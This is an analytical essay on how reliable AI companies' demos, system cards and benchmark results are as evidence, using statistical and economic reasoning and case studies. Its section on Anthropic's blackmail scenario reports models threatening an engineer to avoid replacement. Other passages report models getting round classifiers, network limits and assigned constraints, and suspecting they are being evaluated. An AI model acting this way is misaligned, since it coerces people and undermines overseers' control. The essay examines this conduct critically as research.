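# How reliable AI companies' demonstrations and system cards are as evidence for outsiders

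## What outside observers are shown

Most of what the public knows about an advanced AI model comes from the company that built it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their competitors hold the training records, the versions they never release, and the logs of how their own staff use the models. They show outsiders a smaller set of material, made up of demonstrations, long documents called system cards, and test results they have selected.

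In a demonstration, a presenter shows a model doing a task, live or on film, or just describes it doing so. The presenter chooses the task and the conditions. Anthropic's launch page *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) includes several demonstrations. In one, an early tester finished a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day. In another, Anthropic asked the model to cut loading times across a web app, and it succeeded 39 times out of 40.

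An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies usually report a selection of these tests as scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Anthropic reported a score of 66.4% for Opus 5.5, compared with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports these figures and Anthropic's caution that differences in scores on such tests have become a less reliable guide to differences in real use.

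A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model. It covers the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, and the company's judgement of the risk. Some companies also publish a risk report, a written argument about the danger their models pose, including models used only inside the company.

Regulators and legislators read these documents to decide whether a company needs watching or a law needs changing, and customers read them to decide whether to buy. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) note in *AI Transparency Atlas* that hospitals, schools and public agencies depend on the models but can see little of their risks. Researchers take numbers from the cards that they often cannot produce themselves. Journalists use the cards to cover launches. Exame published its article on the day Opus 5.5 came out, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards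 for autonomous AI* (2026) followed a day later. Both repeated Anthropic's figure that the model tried to get round its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1, but neither gave the number of attempts behind the percentage.

### From model cards to risk reports

In 2019, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that a trained model should come with a short structured sheet. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, by the research group TAIRC, the requested contents included the model's version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the test data and the known limitations. Such a sheet describes only the model, but a product usually also contains instructions the user never sees, filters, outside tools, and sometimes several models with a router choosing between them. Any of these can change the risk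 while the model stays the same.

Meta's researchers therefore described the system as a whole. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, and counts 22 cards that Meta wrote for ordinary users about the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, including those that rank a user's feed.

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was a different kind of document from Meta's. It covered a general-purpose language model and its dangers, including help with weapons. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe early versions, and the card showed answers from an early version beside answers from the launched one. Anthropic's cards are much more like this one than like Meta's. The term "system card" still has no fixed meaning. TAIRC points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes a product that routes requests to different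 models, while the main tests cover only some of them.

Disclosure was at first based on voluntary pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would publish a report with each significant new public model, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised frameworks defining in advance what level of risk they would treat as intolerable. The Seoul text allowed them to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. In September 2026 executives of six companies signed another White House document. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. None of these pledges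 was legally binding, although some statutes now require disclosure. Some system cards have been published late or not at all.

The system cards that companies publish vary in length and emphasis. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of a model released six weeks after its predecessor, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, put Anthropic's card at 244 pages. OpenAI's cards are much shorter, and in *GPT 5.5* he called one of them stingy. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents from five developers and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasized environmental footprint. A reader comparing two companies on the same danger may find that only one of them wrote about it in any detail.

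Anthropic now reports on its models in two kinds of document. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the July predecessor of Opus 5.5, the company explains that a card accompanies each release and covers that model, while a risk report appears on its own schedule and covers all the models together. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), presents its argument as numbered claims, so an outsider can at least see which step to dispute. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 7 is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

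### Four terms

A card is hard to read without some vocabulary, and the same four terms come up in almost every dispute about one.

A *checkpoint* is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. Anthropic tests several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, before a release. The results in the Opus 5 card come from the final checkpoint unless the card notes otherwise. Further training can change both skill and behaviour, so a score from an earlier checkpoint describes a slightly different model from the one released.

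*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to prevent harmful use of a model's abilities. Developers also keep versions without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". Testing the released model gives some idea of what an ordinary user will get, but testing the helpful-only version is a better guide to what someone could get after breaking the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version for testing (METR, 2026).

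*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. A model that fails a task on one plain request may manage it on the fiftieth try with a search engine and a code editor. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task if the testers did little elicitation.

A *threshold* is a level of capability that a company names in its safety policy and ties to stronger protections or closer scrutiny. The company writes the definition and can change it. The August risk report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

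### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day it released the model. Anthropic tested the model against its own framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also tested the model's hacking skill, its responses to harmful requests, and its behavior as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser.

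Two of the thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. Under the definitions in the Opus 5 card, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of a known kind. It reaches CB-2, a much higher threshold, if it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

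The "yes" on CB-1 is less conclusive than it looks. In July Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it treats capable models as passing to be on the safe side. The exact answer matters less once the protections are in place. The "no" on CB-2 matters much more, and Anthropic supported it by arguing that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

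Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as "low", up from "very low" for Opus 5 in July. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed such a change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Because the ratings are words, outsiders can't tell how far apart they are.

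Some of the results are unflattering. In agent tests without the extra production safeguards, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it compared. In longer conversations, the model also did worse than its predecessor on surveillance and influence operations. I would not expect a purely promotional document to include these results, so they are a reason to take the rest more seriously.

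Anthropic made all of these judgements itself. Its launch page names two outside testers, METR and a firm called Frontier Design. METR (2026) reports that it worked under an unpaid agreement, had access to the model over 10 business days, and used five tasks, all aimed at whether the model was speeding up AI research. METR drafted a summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic wrote in the card's opening summary that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its determination on research capabilities. This is modest support, because METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold and that its summary did not assess the model's alignment.

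Anthropic reported in the card that its own measurements had not found a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models. A large speed-up could still fit that statement if it was less than double, was too recent to count as sustained, or owed enough to causes other than AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same card as estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5×.

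METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared six weeks after the card and drew on internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain that share was. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives an AI-attributable rate of about 1.7×, which is below the card's threshold, though the uncertainty extends well above it. METR's 1.9× figure was higher than the 1.7× total in Anthropic's card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 because METR also had data on unreleased models.

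The sentence in the September card may well have been accurate, but a reader who took it to mean that AI was making little difference to Anthropic's pace would have been badly wrong. It is also unsettled whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks it already has. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of where it stands against its policy. Outsiders cannot settle the question by redoing the calculations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

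### Three claims that need different evidence

NPR sorts evaluations by whether they assess what a system can do, problematic behaviour, or a company's safety protocols. The claims in a system card fall into much the same groups, and evidence for one kind of claim is often poor evidence for another.

One honest example is enough to show that a model *can* do something. If Opus 5.5 migrated 680,000 lines of code in a day, then it can do that, even if it fails elsewhere. The example doesn't show how often the model succeeds, how much help it had or how hard the task was, so a customer will want more evidence, though a regulator worried about a dangerous skill may already have enough.

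A claim that a model *cannot* or *will not* do something covers every attempt anyone might make, and testers can make only some of them. A "cannot" claim, such as the CB-2 finding, is only as good as testers' efforts to disprove it by eliciting the capability. A "will not" claim depends on whether the test resembles the situations the model will encounter in use. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results carry over beyond the specific settings of a test. According to Exame, Anthropic also concedes that Opus 5.5 shows signs of often suspecting it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real situations harder to predict.

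Testing the model alone cannot establish that the company *would notice and respond*, because that depends on people and procedures. The evidence would have to be things like monitoring records, the authority of the staff who read them, and what the company did the last time something went wrong. Anthropic publishes a little of this. Its monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, according to the July card. How much the monitoring missed matters more here, and the figure doesn't measure that. Anthropic would need to address it to support Claim 5 of the August risk report, that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated".

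METR, an outside group, has checked one part of that risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic may therefore have been right about the level of risk but late in recognising that its models had crossed the threshold. METR could raise that possibility because it had seen the private version of the report and other internal data, which readers of the public version had not.

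## How choosing what to show changes what it proves

A company can mislead outsiders with only true results, because how it picks them affects how much each one proves. In simple cases, anyone can calculate the size of this effect.

### One success out of how many

The *likelihood ratio* is the standard measure of how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. By Bayes' theorem, a reader should multiply her earlier odds on the first hypothesis by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls such evidence neutral.

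Suppose a company shows a model completing a coding task. A viewer wants to know whether the model is strong and completes such tasks 80% of the time, or weak and completes them 5% of the time. If the company ran the task once and would have shown the result either way, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.05, or 16. A viewer who began at even odds should now be about 94% confident that the model is strong.

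If the company ran the task n times and showed the best run, the film would look the same, but the viewer would learn only that at least one attempt succeeded. For a model with success rate p, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 50 attempts, the strong model is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the weak one also has a 92% chance. The ratio drops to about 1.08, and the viewer's confidence that the model is strong drops to 52%.

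| Attempts | Strong model succeeds at least once | Weak model succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 23% | 4.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92% | 1.08 |

Viewers seldom know n, the number of attempts. Someone who thinks 1 attempt and 50 attempts are equally likely has to average over the two cases, which gives a ratio of about 1.85. An honest company therefore loses most of the credit it deserves when viewers merely suspect selection, unless it can show that it ran the task only once.

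Publishing the number of attempts and successes helps a great deal. Anthropic's figure of 39 successes in 40 attempts on the web app is far better evidence of reliability than the tester's single code migration, since a model with a 5% success rate would essentially never succeed that often. Readers still can't tell how much the choice of task affected the result, because they don't know how many other tasks Anthropic tried before settling on this one.

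Showing only selected results does not weaken the evidence that a model can do a task at all. A model that cannot do the task will not succeed however many times the company tries. One success therefore shows that the model can do it, even if the company discarded a thousand failures, provided that the success is genuine and unlikely to happen by luck. An edited video, such as Google's 2023 Gemini video, may contain no real success of the kind it appears to show, and a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

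### Private testing before Llama 4

Researchers have measured this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the company LMArena. Visitors type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for estimating skill from head-to-head contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model on a leaderboard at once under false names, then publish a score for only the version they preferred. It counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. According to the paper's conference abstract, the 27 private versions led to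 one public model, which ranked second.

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it partly reflects luck. The highest of several such estimates will on average be higher than a single one, even when the models are identical. The size of this gain is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. The objection is good, and the simulated figures deserve little weight.

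The researchers' test on the live site is better evidence. They entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a company that keeps the best of many scores benefits from noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, luck alone would add about 20 points to the best score among 27 identical models.

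LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The two figures are compatible because more votes mean less noise. A gain of that size could lift a model past several others with similar scores, but it would not make a mediocre model a leading one.

A company can also gain because its versions really differ. The researchers entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. New votes would not remove whatever part of that gap was real. LMArena considers helping companies find their best model a benefit of private testing. That's reasonable if the company then releases the version that won. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out that the highly ranked Llama 4 model was not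 the one Meta released to the public.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and LMArena was defending its product. They disagree about whether large companies received special treatment. The researchers say that only a few companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena answers that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still lets a company test several private versions and shares the results only with that company. But it now labels a score preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which should remove most of the luck. The policy does not require a company to disclose how many versions it tried.

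### What a run of failures can rule out

Safety claims often depend on a model's failures. For example, a company might report that its model failed all ten attempts at a dangerous task. A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts would still fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

When many attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 100 failures the rate could still be about 3%, and testers need 299 failures to bring the limit below 1%. No number of failures brings it to zero, so a list of failures can't prove that an ability is absent. Even a low limit may not be reassuring, because an attacker can also try many times. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at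 least once.

This arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent and the testers' elicitation was as good as an attacker's, which repeated attempts alone cannot ensure.

### When silence is bad news

If companies can so easily choose what to show, outsiders might do best to assume the worst about anything left out. The usual sources for this argument, and for its conclusion that companies will therefore hide nothing, are Milgrom (1981) and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

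The argument assumes that the company has a result it can withhold but can't falsify, and that publishing it costs nothing. It also assumes that the company wants outsiders to think as highly as possible of its product. Finally, it assumes that outsiders know the company has a result and know what it wants, and that they reason correctly from all of these premises.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses students' grades to illustrate what economists call *unravelling*. Suppose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The average among the rest is 2.9, so an employer will treat each of them as a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 is then better off revealing their grade. Once they do, the average among those still silent falls to 2.45, which gives the next group a reason to reveal theirs, and so on until only the very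 worst students have nothing to gain.

Milgrom proved the result for a salesman and a buyer. The salesman will be vague only if that leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the truth would. But a buyer who understands his strategy is right on average. If she never underrates the product when he is vague, she can't overrate it either, or she would be too optimistic on average, so vagueness gains him nothing.

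He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then shows the best ones, so the buyer should assume that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, someone reading a launch page with five demonstrations should assume that the model did no better on anything else than on the weakest of the five.

Milgrom acknowledged that he was in effect assuming the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Of his assumptions, this is the one that fails most often for AI companies. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that wouldn't hurt future earnings if released. Smith explains that in Dye's model a manager may have no information, and one who has none can't prove it. The market therefore can't tell whether a silent manager has nothing to report or something to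 hide.

A company can hide a low safety score if outsiders don't know whether it ran the test. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the company never ran the test. If it didn't, their best guess at the score is 50. If it did and is keeping quiet, the score is probably low. Weighing both possibilities, outsiders treat a silent company as if it had scored about 41, so every company with a lower score stays silent. Even a company that scored 5 is treated as a 41. If the chance that the company never ran the test is only 10%, companies with scores up to 24 can still benefit from staying silent.

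When a system card doesn't mention a risk, such as biological weapons, readers often can't tell whether the company found something bad, found nothing, or didn't look. If the company published a complete list of the tests it had run, even without the results, it would be much less able to use this uncertainty to hide bad findings.

The argument also fails if publishing has a downside of its own, a version Smith attributes to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). On the same scale from 0 to 100, if publishing is as bad for a company as losing 10 points, companies that score below 20 will stay silent even when everyone knows they ran the test. AI companies do have real reasons of this kind not to publish, since details of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. But a company with an embarrassing result can give the same reason.

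### Choosing the test itself

A company chooses which tests to run as well as which results to publish. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that this kind of choice can help a persuader even when the audience is perfectly rational and knows what the persuader is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same numbers apply to a company seeking a regulator's approval for its model.

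Suppose the company and the regulator both think the model has a 30% chance of being safe, and the regulator will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. Without any test, the regulator rejects it. With a perfect test, the company wins approval 30% of the time. The company can win approval more often with a test that every safe model passes and that unsafe models pass three times in seven.

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, all 30 safe ones pass a company's safety test, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A regulator who sees a pass calculates that the model is 50% likely to be safe, and approves it. The company therefore wins approval 60% of the time, and half of the approved models are unsafe, even though it published every result honestly and the regulator knew exactly how the test worked.

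A test that unsafe models often pass can still look reasonable, and the company could defend each part of it in public. Suppose an unsafe model succeeds at a dangerous task in 8% of attempts and a safe one never does. If the company makes ten attempts and counts zero successes as a pass, unsafe models will pass about 43% of the time.

The company's test doesn't make the regulator's decisions more accurate. With the test, the regulator correctly approves 30 of the 100 models and correctly rejects 40, so it is right about 70. It would also have been right about 70 if it had rejected every model without testing. The regulator would do better if it could commit to approving only models that were at least 90% likely to be safe. The company's best option would then be a test that about 95% of unsafe models fail, and only a tenth of the approved models would be unsafe.

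Real outsiders are usually worse off than this regulator. Kamenica and Gentzkow assumed that the sender can't conceal or distort the test result and that the receiver can see how the test works. They found that the sender gains only when the receiver would otherwise have said no. By this reasoning, a company that can release a model without anyone's approval has no reason to run an informative test for a regulator, although customers or investors might still want one.

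### Admissions and warnings

In the same example, a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. Only unsafe models fail, so the regulator can be certain that every model it rejects is unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved more generally that if the sender chooses the test that best serves its interests and the receiver still takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver can be certain that the action is right.

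Something similar is true of what companies write. Suppose a company would publish a reassuring finding 90% of the time if it were true and, because of gentle tests and selective reporting, 45% of the time if it were false. Publication then doubles the odds that the finding is true (a likelihood ratio of 2). Suppose the company would publish an embarrassing finding 20% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Publication then multiplies the odds by 20. As this invented example shows, an admission can be strong evidence even from a company that rarely makes one. This is why the unflattering agent results in the Opus 5.5 card are believable.

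An admission gives weaker support to the rest of the document, because companies can have selfish reasons for candour. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. A company that wants readers to trust its main safety claim might admit a few minor faults first. The less an admission harms the company, the less it should add to the credibility of its other claims.

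Some statements that sound like admissions are closer to advertising. If a company warns that its model can find security holes faster than human experts, a regulator may be alarmed, but an investor will conclude that the product is powerful, and a customer with software to defend may want to buy it. The company benefits if people believe the warning, whether or not it is true, so the warning by itself is weak evidence. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview over its hacking ability can be read as an admission of risk or as advertising. A company has much less to gain from reporting that its monitoring missed a model's misbehaviour for weeks, because that exposes a fault in the company and doesn't make the product more attractive.

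A warning is more convincing when the company gives something up to act on it, for example by forgoing revenue or delaying a release. But a limited release might also benefit the company by saving scarce computing power or making customers more eager, so outsiders would need to see the company's internal reasons to know how much it gave up.

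## Edited, contrived and restricted demonstrations

Besides leaving out failures, a presenter can shape a demonstration by editing the recording, building an artificial situation that makes a certain behaviour likely, or describing a few results from a model that hardly anyone else is allowed to use. Outsiders have examined well-known examples of all three, so we know fairly well what the staging changed and what each demonstration still proved.

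### Two edited videos

In December 2023 Google released "Hands-on with Gemini", a video in which a person draws, makes hand gestures and shuffles cups while Google's new model comments almost without delay. Google said in the video's description that it had cut delays and shortened answers. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google's staff had shown the model still frames from the footage and typed the questions, rather than having it respond to live video or speech.

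The typed prompts also gave the model help that viewers never saw. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post that Google published on the same day, shows some of these prompts. In the video, a hand silently makes a few gestures and the model identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. In the post, when the model is given only the picture of the fist, it identifies the gesture as someone knocking on a door. It names the game only after Chen supplies all three pictures together and adds a hint that it's a game. The video also seems to show the model inventing a geography game, but Google's staff had typed out the rules and given examples of a wrong guess and a right one.

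Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video as "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Hsiao argued that the prompts and answers were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts. Nobody has shown that the answers were fake, and a model that could recognise a game from three photographs and a hint was impressive in 2023. But removing a hint makes a task look harder as well as shortening the video. TechCrunch noticed that the typed question about the order of the planets advised the model to consider their distance from the sun, while the spoken version left this advice out. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind then showed a version without that advice, although it did tell the model that it was an expert on planets. He said the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like", but many viewers had taken it for a recording of what Gemini already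 did.

Outsiders worked this out within about a day because Google had published the prompts and linked to them below the video. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg was the first to report the discrepancy.

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving through Californian streets and parking itself, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Confirmation that the video was staged took almost six years. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes the sworn testimony of Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software. He said that Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, that drivers had to take over during test runs, and that one car hit a fence while trying to park. He also said the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system" and did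 not show what customers could buy.

The video still proved that a prepared car could complete a prepared route at least once. It was poor evidence about any other car or road, and because it left out the failed runs, viewers couldn't judge how reliable the car was even on that route. The New York Times reported some of this in 2021 from anonymous sources. Elluswamy's testimony came from a lawsuit by the family of Walter Huang, who died in a Tesla in 2018 (Carpenter, 2023, *Did Tesla’s Autopilot claims cross the line?*). Reporters could compare Google's video with Google's own post, but it took a lawsuit to get a Tesla employee to explain how Tesla had made its film.

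### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

Safety researchers often contrive situations to find out whether a model will misbehave. The best-known example is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values.

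A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Anthropic itself disclosed in the system card that it had designed the scenario to leave the model two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. It also wrote that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had them. Lynch and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could rerun and modify the test.

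Critics said the scenario forced the result. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Anthropic's test scenarios resembled clumsy fiction, and that a model trained to continue text will write whatever seems to fit the plot. Lynch and colleagues partly agreed, acknowledging that they had put the important facts so close together that blackmail may have stood out as the obvious next step.

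Their results give some evidence on whether the models were just playing along. Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. A model knowingly acting out a story probably wouldn't show that pattern. But a model's stated belief may not be what drives its behaviour, and the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random, so some other difference between the runs could explain the gap.

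The reply to this charge is that the test was meant to show that blackmail is possible, not to measure how often it happens. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The reply is good but limited. The scenario removed the model's other options, but the model could still have accepted replacement, and nobody had asked it to blackmail anyone. Blackmail also stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, so the models weren't simply blackmailing anyone whose secrets they had read.

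The percentages are easy to misread. A rate of 96% means that the model resorted to blackmail in nearly every run of one particular scenario. To estimate how often it would happen in use, a researcher would also need to know how often models end up in such situations and what they do when they have better options. Even small changes to the scenario affect the rate. Adding direct instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. That result is useful to developers because it shows that instructions alone are not a sufficient safeguard, but customers can't use either figure as the probability that an assistant will blackmail someone at their company.

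### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. Selected companies and open-source developers got access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Everyone else had to rely mostly on Anthropic's descriptions.

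The claims were about finding *vulnerabilities*, which are software flaws an attacker could use, and developing *exploits*, which are working methods of using them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to develop an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning.

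The most quoted comparison came from a test on part of the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced one only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also claimed to have found thousands more vulnerabilities that it considered high or critical in severity.

Carlini and colleagues were fairly open about the search behind their examples. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but they pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. It was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000.

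Anthropic disclosed much less about the vulnerabilities. More than 99% of them were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some withheld files so that it could later prove it already had them in April, but as Carlini and colleagues noted, a fingerprint doesn't prove anything about what a file contains.

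### The sceptics' case

*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin written within a week of the launch, sharply criticized the Firefox test in particular. Anthropic had run the test without the browser's sandbox, which confines a program to limit the damage from a break-in. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this, but in a footnote. The model also didn't have to find the flaws, since Opus 4.6 had already found them and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them.

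The blog's most damaging point came from the model's system card, which reported that Anthropic had run 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, and that nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. Without those two, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The 181 exploits were therefore mostly repeated uses of the same two flaws. Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded, but the number was weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would do on a wide range of flaws, and a reader of the launch post would not have guessed that it rested on so few.

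In June 2026, flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* objected that outsiders could not verify Anthropic's claims because its launch post, system card and later update gave no reproduction steps. This was true of the great majority of the vulnerabilities, but less so of the few that maintainers had fixed, some of which Anthropic had described in enough detail for others to experiment with.

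AISLE, a startup that sells AI security tools, gave some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download. All eight models it tried detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, took these results as a sign that Mythos Preview might be little more than a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. He also said the head of the company Hugging Face had done a similar experiment, but a reader pointed out in the comments that this was the same AISLE experiment, so Newport had counted it twice.

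The same reader quoted a caveat from AISLE's own post that it had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for. Mythos Preview had started with whole programs. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding that code in a whole program, and a useful tool must also avoid raising false alarms about the large amount of code with nothing wrong. AISLE answered that a good automated system would narrow the search in the same way. This may be true, but the experiment didn't test it, and AISLE sells such systems. The replication therefore shows that small models can recognise some of these flaws, but not that they could have found them at a similar cost.

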